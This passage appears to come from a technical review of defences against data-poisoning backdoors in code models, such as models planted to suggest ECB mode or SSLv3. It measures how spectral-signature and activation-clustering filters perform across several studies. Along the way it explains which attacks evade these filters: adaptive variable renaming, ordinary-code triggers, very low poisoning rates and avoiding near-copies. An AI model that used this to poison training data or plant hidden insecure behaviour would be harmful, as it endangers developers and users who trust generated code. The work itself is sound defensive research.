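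### Files that call the same function

A group of all files that select an AES mode comes closest to a class, because every file contains the same decision and that decision has few possible answers. The files also vary little in language, and poisoned files can make up a large share of the group.

But to form this group, the defender has to know which decision the attacker chose. A defender could filter separately for each function on a list of security-sensitive functions, which would cover all three baits that Schuster and colleagues tested. They also name baits that belong to no particular function, such as off-by-one errors, incomplete escaping of special characters and freeing memory too early. Even for known functions, the defender has to recognize the calls. In their corpus, about 95% of references to Python's SSL module used its usual name, so a plain text search would miss some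 of the rest. Encryption is harder because several modules offer a choice of mode.

The next difficulty is that the group is mixed. In an example with invented counts, a corpus contains 8,000 files that select an AES mode, and the attacker has run a targeted attack.

| Files that select an AES mode | ECB | Secure mode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 640 | 5,760 | 6,400 |
| Planted by the attacker | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
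| All | 1,440 | 6,560 | 8,000 |

Planted files make up 20% of the group, and the insecure ones alone make up 10%. With a 5σ gap, a 10% share would add 2.25σ² of variance, as much as in the image class. But the most likely difference between the insecure planted files and the rest is the use of ECB, which 640 honest files also use. A filter that removed every file using ECB, and no others, would remove 1,440 files. Its false discovery rate would be 44%, and its recall would be 50% because it would miss the attacker's 800 secure examples.

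Insecure code written without malicious intent is too common for a defender to ignore. Before any attack, Schuster and colleagues' GPT-2 gave the obsolete SSLv3 an average probability of 21.4% among the possible completions. Two of the three repositories in their case studies already misused encryption, which the researchers noticed only after a reviewer pointed it out. The attacker may also add many secure examples. The targeted data poisoning attack on GPT-2 used 3,000 of them alongside 3,000 insecure ones.

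A defender who knows that the bait is ECB also doesn't need activations to find it, because searching the text for ECB would produce the same 1,440 files. Schuster and colleagues note that a defender with this knowledge can look for files with many references to the trigger or bait. The defender would still need a filter that separates the 800 planted ECB files from the 640 legitimate ones, and the way the group was formed doesn't distinguish them.

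### Clusters found in the data

The defender can also form the groups with an algorithm, such as k-means run on the activations of all files. This requires no knowledge of the attack, but the defender has to choose the number of clusters. The clusters will reflect whatever varies most in the activations, which for code is probably language, framework or project.

If the planted files look like ordinary files apart from one line, they will scatter over these clusters roughly in proportion to cluster size, so a corpus with ε = 0.001 will split into clusters with ε close to 0.001. Clustering still helps because files within a cluster resemble each other, which reduces the ordinary spread. In the example above, the spread would have to shrink by a factor of about 6.3 before a gap of 5σ, where σ is the original spread, added as much variance as the files in the cluster have. Smaller clusters would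 reduce the spread further, but each would give the filter fewer examples for estimating the main direction.

Planted files may also have so much in common that they form their own cluster. The filter then has no clean files in that cluster to compare them with. Someone would have to recognize the cluster among perhaps thousands of others, many of which contain equally uniform files, such as generated code or copies of the same library.

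This problem already arises with classifiers. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which combines the two filters for medical images, needs a threshold to suppress the splits that 2-means makes even in clean classes. The method also replaces each spectral score with its rank within the class, since raw scores from different classes aren't comparable. But the top 10% of every class then counts as spectrally suspicious, whether or not the class contains poison. With thousands of clusters and at most a few poisoned ones, nearly all of these flags would be false.

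In a targeted attack, similarity to the target may not help a defender group the planted files. Schuster and colleagues ran a simple test of this with MOSS, a code plagiarism detector. It matched an average of 42 lines between the target repository and five sets of planted files, compared with 46 lines for random sets of training files of the same size. The planted files shared enough text with the target for the model to recognize it, but too little to raise a general similarity score.

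Repositories are another ready-made grouping. The 800 planted files came to about 180,000 lines of code on average. A single repository containing all of them would look unusual, because only 1.5% of repositories in the training corpus had more files or bigger ones. But repositories with more than 180,000 lines supplied about 42% of the corpus's code, so a defender can't simply drop them.

### One choice in a varied program

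An attacker who backdoors a classifier wants many different inputs to produce one output. With a completion model, the attacker wants to change one choice, such as the encryption mode, in programs that otherwise vary as much as before. After that choice, each poisoned file continues with its own variable names, error messages and calls, which the model also has to predict.

Souly and colleagues draw a related distinction among earlier attacks on language models. Most of the attacks they list reduce the model's output to something uniform, such as gibberish or one repeated phrase. Inserting vulnerabilities into code is one of two exceptions. A model with that backdoor still writes varied, sensible programs, and it would sometimes have written the insecure part without the backdoor.

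A classifier gives one answer per image, and the mark decides it, so training amplifies the mark in the activations that a filter works with. A code model makes 999 predictions in a file of 1,000 tokens, and the bait may account for only a handful of them. Amplifying the trigger therefore reduces the training loss where the security choice comes up but does little to reduce it elsewhere.

A filter that represents a file by the average of its activations over all tokens loses much of what is left. Suppose the planted line shifts the activations at m of a file's T positions by a vector δ. The file's average then shifts by

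(m/T)δ.

With five affected positions out of 1,000, the gap is 0.5% of δ. The variance that the poison adds depends on the square of the gap, so it is 40,000 times smaller than it would be for a filter that looked only at those five positions. Some of the ordinary variation also shrinks because random differences between tokens cancel out, but differences in language and project style remain because they affect nearly every token in the file. This is a derivation, and it probably overstates the loss somewhat, since activations at later tokens also depend on earlier lines and may carry a trace of the planted line.

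Taking the activations where the model makes the security choice would avoid the averaging, but the defender would again need to know the trigger to find that point. The defender's task is much easier when an attacker teaches a code model to produce the same sentence for every triggered input, because the poisoned examples share their entire output.

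## Code tasks where every poisoned example has the same output

Some studies have used spectral signatures to find nearly all the poisoned examples in a code dataset, but they tested models that describe code, not models that write it. In method-name prediction, a model predicts a function's name from its body. In code summarization, it writes a sentence about what a function does. The attacker chooses one name or sentence and attaches it to every poisoned function.

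The fixed output is in effect a target label. The poisoned functions differ from each other, as images of planes and cars with the same trigger do, but they all have the same answer in the training data, so a defender could group examples by it. If an attacker poisons 5% of 300,000 functions, 15,000 of them have an identical summary, and counting repeated summaries would find them without any model activations. The same count over code completions would mostly find ordinary repetition, because unpoisoned code also uses ECB.

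### Dead code and ten singular vectors

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, trained models to predict method names from about 490,000 Java functions or 408,000 Python functions. Every poisoned function was labeled "create entry". The trigger was dead code, meaning statements that never run. In some tests every poisoned function contained the same dead code, and in others each contained a random variant. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the backdoored models predicted "create entry" for more than 93% of triggered functions in seven of eight tests.

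A defender doesn't know which name the attacker chose, so the two researchers put all training functions into one group. The original filter's single direction was often not enough, so they scored each function along the top k directions instead:

s(x) = ‖(R(x) − R̂)Vᵀ‖₂

The rows of V are the top k singular vectors. With k = 1, the formula ranks examples exactly as the original filter does. They chose k = 10, arguing that dead code changes the structure of a function and so shows up in several directions, unlike a single bright pixel.

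The covariance formula suggests another reason. In a pooled group, the poison adds so little variance that its direction may rank well below first but still be in the top ten. But using more directions also raises the scores of clean functions that are merely unusual, and recall did not rise steadily with k.

The choice of activations mattered as much. One model was a recurrent network with an encoder that reads the function and a decoder that writes its name. The filter removed at least 97% of the poisoned functions in 14 of 16 tests when it used the encoder's final state. One of the two failures came from varied dead code at a 1% rate in Java, where recall was 3.9% and the backdoor survived. The other model, code2seq, reads paths through the syntax tree. Recall was at most 32% with its encoder output, but at least 93% in 13 of 16 tests with activations from the decoder's attention mechanism.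 High recall didn't always remove the backdoor. In one Java test, the filter caught 96% of the poisoned functions, but the attack still succeeded 31.6% of the time after retraining.

### Varying the output, then the trigger

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also tested an output that varied with the input, the correct method name with the word "new" in front. The table gives the recurrent network's recall on Java, in percent, for both kinds of output. The poisoning rate was 5% for the fixed output and 10% for the varying one. An attention vector is the decoder's weighted summary of the input as it writes one word.

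| Representation | Fixed output, same dead code | Fixed output, varied dead code | Varying output, same dead code | Varying output, varied dead code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's final state | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 99.0 |
| Most extreme attention vector | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 93.7 |
| Average attention vector | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Average decoder state | 100.0 | 100.0 | 29.0 | 37.6 |
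| Separate decoder states | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| Average of the input's word vectors | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

Any activation from deeper in the network can reveal the poisoned examples when they all have the same output. Most of the decoder's activations no longer do so when the output varies, even with twice as much poisoned data to find, because the outputs for the poisoned functions share only one word. Averaging the attention vectors over the whole function name dilutes the signal from that word, much as averaging over a file dilutes the signal from a planted line. Scoring each function by its most extreme attention vector avoids this dilution and keeps recall high.

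The encoder's final state also still works for detection, because it reflects the function the model has read, including the dead code. A weaker backdoor may explain part of the drop elsewhere, since these models gave the attacker's output for only 68% to 70% of triggered functions.

If the encoder picks up the trigger, a less conspicuous trigger should get past the filter even when the output is fixed. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*. They fine-tuned three pre-trained code models (CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5) on 300,000 Python functions, 5% of them poisoned. For summarization, the fixed output was a sentence saying that the function loads training data safely from disk. Their adaptive triggers rename variables differently in each function, so the poisoned functions share no piece of code. The table shows recall when the filter removes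 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker planted, averaged over one, two and three singular vectors.

| Trigger | Summarization | Method names |
|---|---|---|
| Same dead code | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| Varied dead code | 99.7% | 79.1% |
| Adaptive renaming | 6.9% | 36.8% |

The paper defines its detection rate as the share of removed examples that are poisoned. That share can't exceed 67% when the filter removes 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples, so the figures must be recall, the share of poisoned examples that are removed.

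All three attacks used the same fixed output, but how well the filter worked depended on the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the adaptive attack, which renames variables, still succeeded for 93% of triggered inputs in summarization and 77% in naming, against 10% to 12% for dead code. Human detection also varied with the trigger. Three programmers who checked samples of the training data found all the functions with identical dead code and 89% of those with varied dead code, but only about 4% of those with renamed variables.

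The filter's good results for dead code also weakened as poison became rarer. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it found none of the functions with varied dead code in either task. It found 92% of those with identical dead code in summarization, but only 48% in naming.

Activation clustering failed against all three triggers. Yang and colleagues expected its smaller cluster to hold about as many examples as the attacker had planted. That cluster held between 6% and 48% of the data, and at most 12% of the examples in it were poisoned.

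### What a filter throws away when poison is rare

Sun, Du and colleagues (2022) proposed in *CoProtector* that maintainers who don't want companies to train on their code add poisoned examples to their repositories, along with a notice saying so. The team then tested whether a company that ignored the notice could filter out the poison. They used 394,471 Java functions with comments to train a model that searches for code matching a description. The poisoned examples contained marker words, scrambled names or both, and did not all have the same complete output.

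When poison made up less than 1% of the data, over 89.4% of the examples the filters discarded were clean. The paper calls this a false positive rate, but it is the false discovery rate. The spectral filter discarded 1.5 times as many examples as the team had planted, so it caught at most about 16% of the planted ones.

Activation clustering discarded 49.2% of the data when none of it was poisoned. With 0.1% poison, a model retrained after activation clustering had 30.2% lower search quality than one trained on the original data, and a model retrained after spectral signatures had 1.0% lower search quality.

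### Tuning the filter

These studies each tried only a few settings, so a different configuration might have worked better. Le and colleagues tested this possibility on Python code summarization. They used the three kinds of trigger above at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, giving nine scenarios. The fixed output was again a single sentence about loading from the disk safely. For each scenario they tried 28 settings, or 252 combinations in total: seven values of k from 1 to 50, representations from either CodeBERT or CodeT5, and removal of either 10% or 15% of the data.

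Earlier work usually used k = 10 and removed a share of the training data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues call this setting suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, although in their table its attack success rate differs from that of the best setting in only five. At a 1% poisoning rate, both settings stopped every attack. The table shows the attack success rate after filtering and retraining at the higher poisoning rates.

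| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual setting | Best of 28 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dead code | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Same dead code | 10% | 100.00% | 42.11% |
| Varied dead code | 5% | 100.00% | 4.29% |
| Varied dead code | 10% | 100.00% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive renaming | 5% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adaptive renaming | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

These figures conflict with those of Yang and colleagues for the same task and poisoning rate. With CodeBERT at 5% poisoning, they found that filtering cut the attack success rate of identical dead-code triggers to 8% but left that of adaptive triggers at 96%. Le and colleagues found nearly the reverse under the usual setting.

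Some of the difference probably comes from how the studies measured attack success. Yang and colleagues also ran the filter on the triggered test inputs and counted every flagged input as a failed attack, so a model could still contain a backdoor even if its attacks failed by this measure. They used at most three singular vectors in their detection tests, while Le and colleagues used up to 50 and removed more data. Nobody has yet separated these explanations with a controlled comparison, so it is premature to call either trigger harder to detect.

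The best number of singular vectors, k, depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average with k below 10, and 10.8% of the time with k of 10 or more. The covariance formula would predict this if the poison's direction ranks low when poison is rare. At 5% and 10%, attacks succeeded slightly less often with smaller values of k (75.9% against 82.2%, and 90.1% against 91.7%), but the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the difference may be chance.

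In tests with adaptive triggers, Le and colleagues also compared the examples the filter missed with those it caught. The missed functions were longer than the caught ones at all three poisoning rates with CodeBERT's representations, but shorter with CodeT5's. Length, an ordinary property of code, therefore seems to influence the scores, in opposite directions for the two models.

### Judging a filter without retraining

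Researchers usually measure recall instead of retraining a model at every setting, but across all 252 combinations, recall's rank correlation with the defense's actual success was only 0.31, where 1 would mean that both rank the settings identically. Le and colleagues propose the negative predictive value, the share of kept examples that are clean, which had a rank correlation of 0.76 with success. In the earlier example with 10,000 files, the filter kept 9,850, of which 9,820 were clean, so the negative predictive value is 99.7%.

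Let R be the recall and r the share of all examples that the filter removes. Then

negative predictive value = 1 − ε(1−R)/(1−r).

If a defense removes 10% of the data with 80% recall, poison makes up 0.2% of the remaining data when the poisoning rate ε was 1%, and 1.1% when ε was 5%. The model in the second case trains on five times as much poison, so recall is a poor way to compare results across poisoning rates.

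However, the two measures rank settings identically when the poisoning rate and removal share are fixed. Le and colleagues report almost equal correlations at a poisoning rate of 1% (0.86 and 0.87) but very different ones at 5% (−0.05 and 0.57). The formula doesn't explain the large gap at 5% unless the attacks planted different numbers of examples at the same nominal rate, so the exact coefficients deserve some caution.

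A small experiment on a newer model also shows the limits of the measure. Le and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a code model with 1.5 billion parameters and, like most current completion models, no separate encoder. They compared k = 10 with k = 50.

| Trigger | Attack success, k = 10 | Attack success, k = 50 | Negative predictive value, k = 10 | Negative predictive value, k = 50 |
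|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive renaming | 25.0% | 12.5% | 99.9555% | 99.9557% |
| Varied dead code | 100.0% | 50.0% | 99.9568% | 99.9568% |
| Same dead code | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9076% | 99.9176% |

For varied dead code, the attack success rate halved while the negative predictive value stayed the same to four decimal places. By the formula above, the filter had removed more than 90% of the poisoned examples in every row, yet the attack with identical dead code still succeeded every time. All the success rates are multiples of 12.5%, which is consistent with only eight triggered inputs per test, so the halving may reflect just a few answers.

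The negative predictive value also requires knowing which examples are poisoned. Researchers who planted the poison can compute it, but a defender with a real corpus cannot.

### What carries over to insecure completions

Anyone who cites these results to support a filter for code completion has to separate the effect of the fixed output from the effect of the trigger.

The decoder's activations exposed the poison mainly because the output was fixed. An insecure completion is closer to the test in which the model had to put "new" before a correct name, but it should be even harder to detect. Method names in Yang and colleagues' Python data averaged two tokens, so one extra word was a large part of the output, while ECB is a tiny part of a typical file.

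The advice on choosing k also depends on the fixed output. A defender needs the poisoning rate to choose k, and Le and colleagues suggest inferring it from test scores. If the test data come from the same poisoned source and the rate is high, a model should score well above published results. Their clean model had a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference texts, from 0 to 100) of 17.7, while the backdoored models scored about 26 on test data with 10% poison.

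The fixed sentence accounts for almost all of this rise. A model that reproduces it exactly scores 100 on a tenth of the test, which gives an overall score of 0.9 × 17.7 + 0.1 × 100 = 25.9. A backdoored completion model would gain much less from predicting a few insecure tokens correctly, so it would be hard to infer the poisoning rate from its score.

The encoder results depend more on the trigger, and they might carry over to attacks that insert unusual code into every poisoned file. Schuster and colleagues used ordinary code as triggers, which gives filters even less to detect than the renamed functions, where recall was 7% and 37%. The functions were also short, about 125 tokens on average, which leaves less unrelated code to hide a trigger. The lowest poisoning rate in the spectral signature tests on naming and summarization was 0.5%, five times the rate in the earlier example of 800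 poisoned files among 800,000.

The tuning results are still the best argument for trying spectral signatures on completion data. Changing one parameter cut the average attack success rate at 1% poisoning from 98% to 11%, so a failed test with k = 1 is weak evidence against the method. Someone filtering a large corpus should also expect low poisoning rates.

But Le and colleagues removed 10% or 15% of the data to get this result, so at least nine out of ten discarded examples were clean. They also found the best setting for each scenario only by retraining and attacking the model, and they caution that their findings may not apply to code generation. A defender could do something similar by planting known poison in a copy of the corpus and picking the setting that removes it best. But that setting might not work on other kinds of poison, since Le and colleagues found no setting that worked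 against every trigger and poisoning rate they tried.

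## Running the filters on poisoned completion data

Insecure completions mostly lack the repeated output that filters can find in naming and summarization data. Researchers have run the filters on data planted to make a model write insecure code in at least four studies. Three used code completion models, and the fourth used models that write code from an English description. All four used small models, the largest with 350 million parameters, and scored the filters against a list of the files the researchers had planted.

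### A defender who has the attacker's files

Schuster and colleagues ran both filters on GPT-2 and Pythia, with ECB mode or SSLv3 as the bait. There are no class labels for testing a suspect cluster, so someone still has to decide which cluster is poisoned and where to set the cutoff for spectral scores. Schuster and colleagues assumed a very strong defender, who has files containing the bait from the attacker's own poisoning set.

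They ran the poisoned model on clean and planted files and recorded its last hidden state for each. They clustered these vectors with Chen and colleagues' method and scored them with spectral signatures, using the cutoff Tran and colleagues suggest. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Attack | Bait | Clustering: false positive rate | Clustering: recall | Spectral: false positive rate | Spectral: recall |
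|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Untargeted | ECB | 81.0 | 86.0 | 83.2 | 80.0 |
| GPT-2 | Untargeted | SSLv3 | 45.0 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 43.0 |
| GPT-2 | Targeted | ECB | 41.2 | 92.3 | 89.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-2 | Targeted | SSLv3 | 42.9 | 73.0 | 57.2 | 57.0 |
| Pythia | Untargeted | ECB | 87.5 | 100.0 | 54.8 | 39.0 |
| Pythia | Untargeted | SSLv3 | 33.6 | 100.0 | 20.5 | 98.0 |
| Pythia | Targeted | ECB | 54.9 | 100.0 | 50.1 | 42.3 |
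| Pythia | Targeted | SSLv3 | 44.5 | 99.7 | 17.8 | 100.0 |

Schuster and colleagues give no formula for the false positive rate, but they describe high rates as losing a substantial part of the legitimate corpus, so they appear to mean the share of clean files removed, not the false discovery rate. If so, a filter does better than deleting files at random only if its recall is higher than its false positive rate, because random deletion removes the same share of poisoned and clean files.

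Spectral signatures failed this test in six of the eight settings. The recall figures are whole percentages for untargeted attacks and multiples of a third of a percentage point for targeted ones, consistent with samples of 100 and 300 poisoned files. If so, recall has a standard error of 4 to 5 points in the untargeted tests and 2 to 3 points in the targeted ones. Chance could then explain three of the six gaps (0.2, 3.2 and 5.8 points) but probably not the other three (7.1, 7.8 and 15.8 points). In those three, the planted files scored lower than the clean ones, so the filter removed clean files at a higher rate.

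In the two remaining settings, both attacks on Pythia with the SSLv3 bait, spectral signatures caught 98% and 100% of the poisoned files and removed about a fifth of the clean ones. Schuster and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that Pythia learned SSLv3 much better than ECB, which data poisoning never made its first suggestion, and that a barely learned backdoor leaves little trace in a model's activations. But GPT-2 learned the ECB bait perfectly in the untargeted attack, and the filter still did no better than chance.

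Activation clustering did better than random deletion in all eight settings, by 5 to 66 points, but it removed at least a third of the clean files every time. For the untargeted ECB attack on GPT-2, the cluster marked as poisoned contained 86% of the poisoned files but also 81% of the clean ones, so 2-means evidently split the files by something other than the poison.

### The corpus that a filter leaves behind

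The table shows what these rates would mean for a defender with a corpus of 100,000 files, 800 of them poisoned, in three of the settings above. All its figures are derived.

| Setting | Filter | Clean files removed | Poisoned files left | Files left | Poisoning rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untargeted ECB | Spectral signatures | 82,534 | 160 | 16,826 | 0.95% |
| GPT-2, targeted ECB | Activation clustering | 40,870 | 62 | 58,391 | 0.11% |
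| Pythia, targeted SSLv3 | Spectral signatures | 17,658 | 0 | 81,542 | 0% |

In the first row, the filter removes four out of five poisoned files, yet the poisoning rate rises from 0.80% to 0.95% because it removes an even larger share of the clean files. In general, a filter multiplies the ratio of poisoned to clean files by

(1 − recall)/(1 − false positive rate),

which is 0.200/0.168 ≈ 1.19 in this case. The third row is the best result in the study, but about 96% of the files that the filter removes are clean.

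These figures depend on the measured rates carrying over to a real corpus, which is doubtful. Schuster and colleagues don't state the ratio of poisoned to clean files in their test. If it was much higher than 0.8%, dilution would make spectral signatures less effective in the corpus than in the test.

The first row also looks less bad if the number of poisoned files matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors, because the number falls from 800 to 160. However, deleting 80% of the corpus at random would reduce the number just as much and keep slightly more clean code.

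An attack can also work with 160 poisoned files among 80,000. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CodeGen, a 350-million-parameter completion model, on this mixture of Python files. The poisoned files contained insecure code that left web pages open to scripts injected by an attacker. After one pass through the data, the insecure code appeared in 45% of completions for triggered prompts, averaged over two versions of the attack. With the same 160 poisoned files among 160,000, the figure was 33%. A third version did not become consistently weaker when the clean data doubled.

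### Twenty secure files and twenty insecure ones

Yan and colleagues repeated the two filter tests on their own attack. They took 20 files with the insecure code and 20 with its secure counterpart, and recorded the activations of a model after its first pass through the poisoned data. Activation clustering flagged 85% of each group. Spectral signatures flagged 70% of the insecure files and 80% of the secure ones.

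On whole files, clustering flagged 17 insecure files and 17 secure ones, and spectral signatures flagged 14 insecure files and 16 secure ones. The percentages for the secure files must be conventional false positive rates. If 85% were a false discovery rate, 17 correct flags would imply about 96 wrong ones, but the test contained only 20 secure files.

Yan and colleagues consider the result consistent with that of Schuster and colleagues, but the two tests compare different things. Yan and colleagues took both the insecure and the secure files from the poisoning set, where files come in pairs that differ only in the trigger and the security choice. All 40 files therefore count as poisoned. The result is evidence that the filters can't tell an attacker's insecure examples from the attacker's secure ones, but it doesn't show whether either kind would stand out among ordinary files.

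The sample is also small. Flagging 14 of 20 files is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Forty vectors are too few to estimate a main direction of variation in this model's 1,024-dimensional activations. If the true variance were σ² in every direction, the largest variance measured in such a sample would be about 37σ² by chance alone. Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, so this overstates the problem, but a test with thousands of files could easily come out differently.

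### Finding copies instead of backdoors

The best evidence that spectral signatures work on completion data comes from *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*. The researchers fine-tuned the same 350-million-parameter CodeGen model on about 3 GB of Python code, with a nominal poisoning rate of 2%. They averaged the model's last hidden state over all tokens in each file and discarded the 2% of the data with the highest spectral signature scores.

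Discarding 2% of the data removed roughly 56% to 66% of the poisoned samples in nine of ten attacks. Between 18% and 30% of the discarded samples were clean, or about half a percent of all clean data. Discarding 3% raised the share of poisoned samples removed to around 80%. In tests by Schuster and colleagues, the same filter removed 18% to 90% of the clean files.

The published precision and recall together imply that about 2.5% of the data was poisoned. Discarding 2% of the data could therefore remove at most about 80% of the poisoned samples, so the recall is closer to its maximum than it looks.

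The researchers don't report retraining a model on the filtered data, but their other experiments suggest that removing 60% of the poison would have changed little, since it would have left a poisoning rate of about 1%. In the two attacks that worked best at several rates, 64% and 65% of completions for triggered prompts were insecure at a nominal rate of 1%, compared with 66% and 68% at 2%. The attacks became much weaker only at 0.2%, where 13% and 32% of these completions were insecure. The filter would need a recall of more than 90% to bring the rate down that far. To catch every poisoned sample, it had to discard about 13% of the data in one of these attacks and 10% in the other.

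The poisoned files were also unusually easy to find. For each of the nine attacks, the researchers made 8,400 planted files by copying only 40 ordinary files 210 times each. They left one copy in seven unchanged and edited a few tokens or lines in the rest. These near-copies create a strong pattern in the corpus that is unrelated to insecure code.

The researchers found hardly any difference between the individual scores of the edited copies and those of the unchanged ones. Some clean files that happened to contain the trigger had very low scores. The researchers suspected that the filter was detecting duplicates, so they tested it on a poisoned dataset with almost no near-copies. Discarding 2% of that dataset removed only about 1.6% of the poison. Reaching a recall of 80% required discarding 86% of the data, which is slightly worse than deleting files at random.

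When the researchers repeated six attacks without near-copies, four still produced insecure code in 46% to 64% of completions, and the other two became much weaker. An attacker can therefore build a working backdoor without the near-copies that the filter relies on.

The study's failed attacks support the same explanation. Three of the nine attacks failed on this model, with insecure code in 1% to 6% of completions for triggered prompts. The filter still caught about 59% to 64% of their poisoned samples, at least as large a share as in the attacks that worked. If the filter were responding to the backdoor, it should have caught a smaller share in the attacks that left almost no backdoor in the model.

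Averaging over a file nearly erases the effect of a planted line, but it keeps almost everything that copies of the file have in common, because they match at nearly every position. This helps explain why copies stand out and planted lines don't. Training on 210 versions of the same file probably also makes the model's activations on it unusual. A score based on how well the poisoned model predicted each file showed the same pattern. It identified about half of the poisoned samples in most attacks, but only 1% in one of them after the researchers removed the near-copies.

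The exception was the tenth attack, whose trigger contains numbers that specify which words the model should copy from the prompt into its suggestion. Discarding 2% of the data removed only 31% of the poisoned samples, and removing 80% of them required discarding 67% of the data. The attack used 120 original files with 70 copies each, and having fewer copies of each file than the other attacks may have made it harder to detect. But its files also differed in content, and the researchers didn't vary the number of copies separately. The poor detection mattered less because this attack succeeded at most 23% of the time at a 2% poisoning rate and needed a 10% rate to work reasonably well, even on larger models.

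Using more than one singular vector made little difference, as the results for one, two, five, seven and ten vectors mostly lie within two percentage points of each other. Le and colleagues needed ten or more vectors to find the poison in code summarization at a poisoning rate of 1%, perhaps because the poison's direction ranked lower in their data than the direction of 8,400 near-copies did here.

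The results also come from a much higher poisoning rate than an attacker would need. Schuster and colleagues used 800 insecure files in most of their experiments, which would be only about 0.2% of this training set. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports that spectral signatures were ineffective at extremely low poisoning rates, even on a task where the attacker can use a fixed output.

The researchers tested only the last hidden layer, and another layer might work better. But a defender can't find the best layer by trying them all, because comparing their results requires knowing which files are poisoned.

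### Poison without a trigger

The attacks described so far pair a bait with a context in which the model should suggest it. Triggerless poisoning has no such context. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* tested both filters on triggerless poisoned data, using models that turn an English description into Python code.

The training set had 1,200 pairs of description and code. The poisoned share ranged from 0% to 20%, in steps of 5% (60 pairs). Each of the three models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, has an encoder that reads the description and a decoder that writes the code.

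The study scored the filters by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of removed examples that are poisoned, or one minus the false discovery rate. F1 is hard to judge alone because it rises with the poisoning rate even for a useless filter. If a filter flags every example, its recall is 1 and its precision is ε, so

F1 = 2ε/(1 + ε).

The table includes this value for comparison. The last column shows the result for Semgrep, an open-source program that searches code for known insecure patterns.

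| Poisoning rate | Flag everything (derived) | Spectral, CodeBERT | Spectral, CodeT5+ | Spectral, AST-T5 | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

The best F1 for spectral signatures was 0.34, for CodeT5+ at a poisoning rate of 20%. Flagging all 1,200 examples would have scored 0.33. This comparison slightly understates the filter's performance, because half of the 120 or so examples it flagged were poisoned, against 20% of the whole set. But it missed three quarters of the poisoned examples, and an attacker is unlikely to reach a 20% poisoning rate in a large corpus.

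With CodeBERT at 5% poisoning, recall was 10% and precision 5%. Flagging 10% of the examples at random would give the same scores on average. At 20% poisoning, the filter found only 2% of the poisoned examples, much worse than random flagging. The study attributes this to CodeBERT's weak representations, since CodeBERT also wrote much worse code than the other two models.

The choice of representation probably weakened the filter with all three models. The study took each example's vector from the encoder, following earlier work in which the encoder read the attacker's dead code. In triggerless poisoning, the encoder reads the same description whether the code paired with it is secure or insecure. The filter could therefore find the poison only indirectly, for instance if the attacked descriptions were about different tasks from the rest or if training on insecure code had changed the encoder.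 The decoder is a more natural place to look for the poison because it learns to write the insecure code.

The study ran activation clustering on each model's last hidden layer, using four combinations of dimensionality reduction and clustering methods. The best F1 was 0.40, for AST-T5. CodeT5+ reached 0.34, about what flagging every sample would score at a 20% poisoning rate. Precision rarely exceeded 0.3 to 0.5.

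On unpoisoned data, a filter's accuracy is the share of examples it leaves alone. Accuracy was 39% for one combination with CodeT5+ and 45% for another with AST-T5, so these filters flagged 61% and 55% of a clean dataset. A third combination, again with CodeT5+, flagged only 1%. Because the first two filters flagged more than half of the data, they must have flagged the larger of the two clusters. The size test that Chen and colleagues proposed for classifiers would have flagged the smaller cluster, but it would still have discarded 39% and 45% of the clean examples.

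The study doesn't report how often the poisoned models wrote insecure code. It measured only how closely their output matched the reference code, and this match barely changed with the poisoning rate. Some of the models may therefore have learned little from the poison, in which case their activations would contain little for a filter to find.

Semgrep did better than either filter at every poisoning rate in the table. It found between 58% and 62% of the poisoned examples whether they made up 5% or 20% of the data. This stability is expected because Semgrep judges each example separately, so it doesn't need the poisoned examples to form a group large enough to stand out.

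Semgrep still raised frequent false alarms. It flagged 91 of the 1,200 examples in the clean dataset, but only 38 of the 960 clean examples at 20% poisoning. False alarms fell by more than half while the number of clean examples fell by a fifth, probably in part because Semgrep had been flagging the secure versions of some programs that the attack then replaced. If so, some of its correct flags were triggered by the kind of program and would have appeared without the attack.

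The dataset is a small set of short snippets, with about 44 tokens of code in a secure example and 50 in an insecure one. The insecure part is a much larger share of such a snippet than of a typical source file, which should make detection easier than in a real corpus, at least for a filter that uses activations on the code.

### Setting the threshold

All four studies required a choice of how many files to remove, and a real defender has no good way to make that choice for code completion. The table uses calculated figures to show how different guesses of ε would affect a corpus of 800,000 files, 800 of them poisoned, under the original 1.5εn rule in the best case, where the filter ranks every poisoned file above every clean one.

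| Guessed poisoning rate | Files removed | Highest possible recall | Fewest clean files removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 120 | 15% | 0 |
| 0.1% (correct) | 1,200 | 100% | 400 |
| 1% | 12,000 | 100% | 11,200 |
| 5% | 60,000 | 100% | 59,200 |

Even a perfect filter misses most of the poison if the defender guesses a poisoning rate ten times too low, and it removes 14 clean files for every poisoned one if the guess is ten times too high. The defender also removes files when there is no attack. In the triggerless experiment, spectral signatures flagged 10% of the clean dataset for every model.

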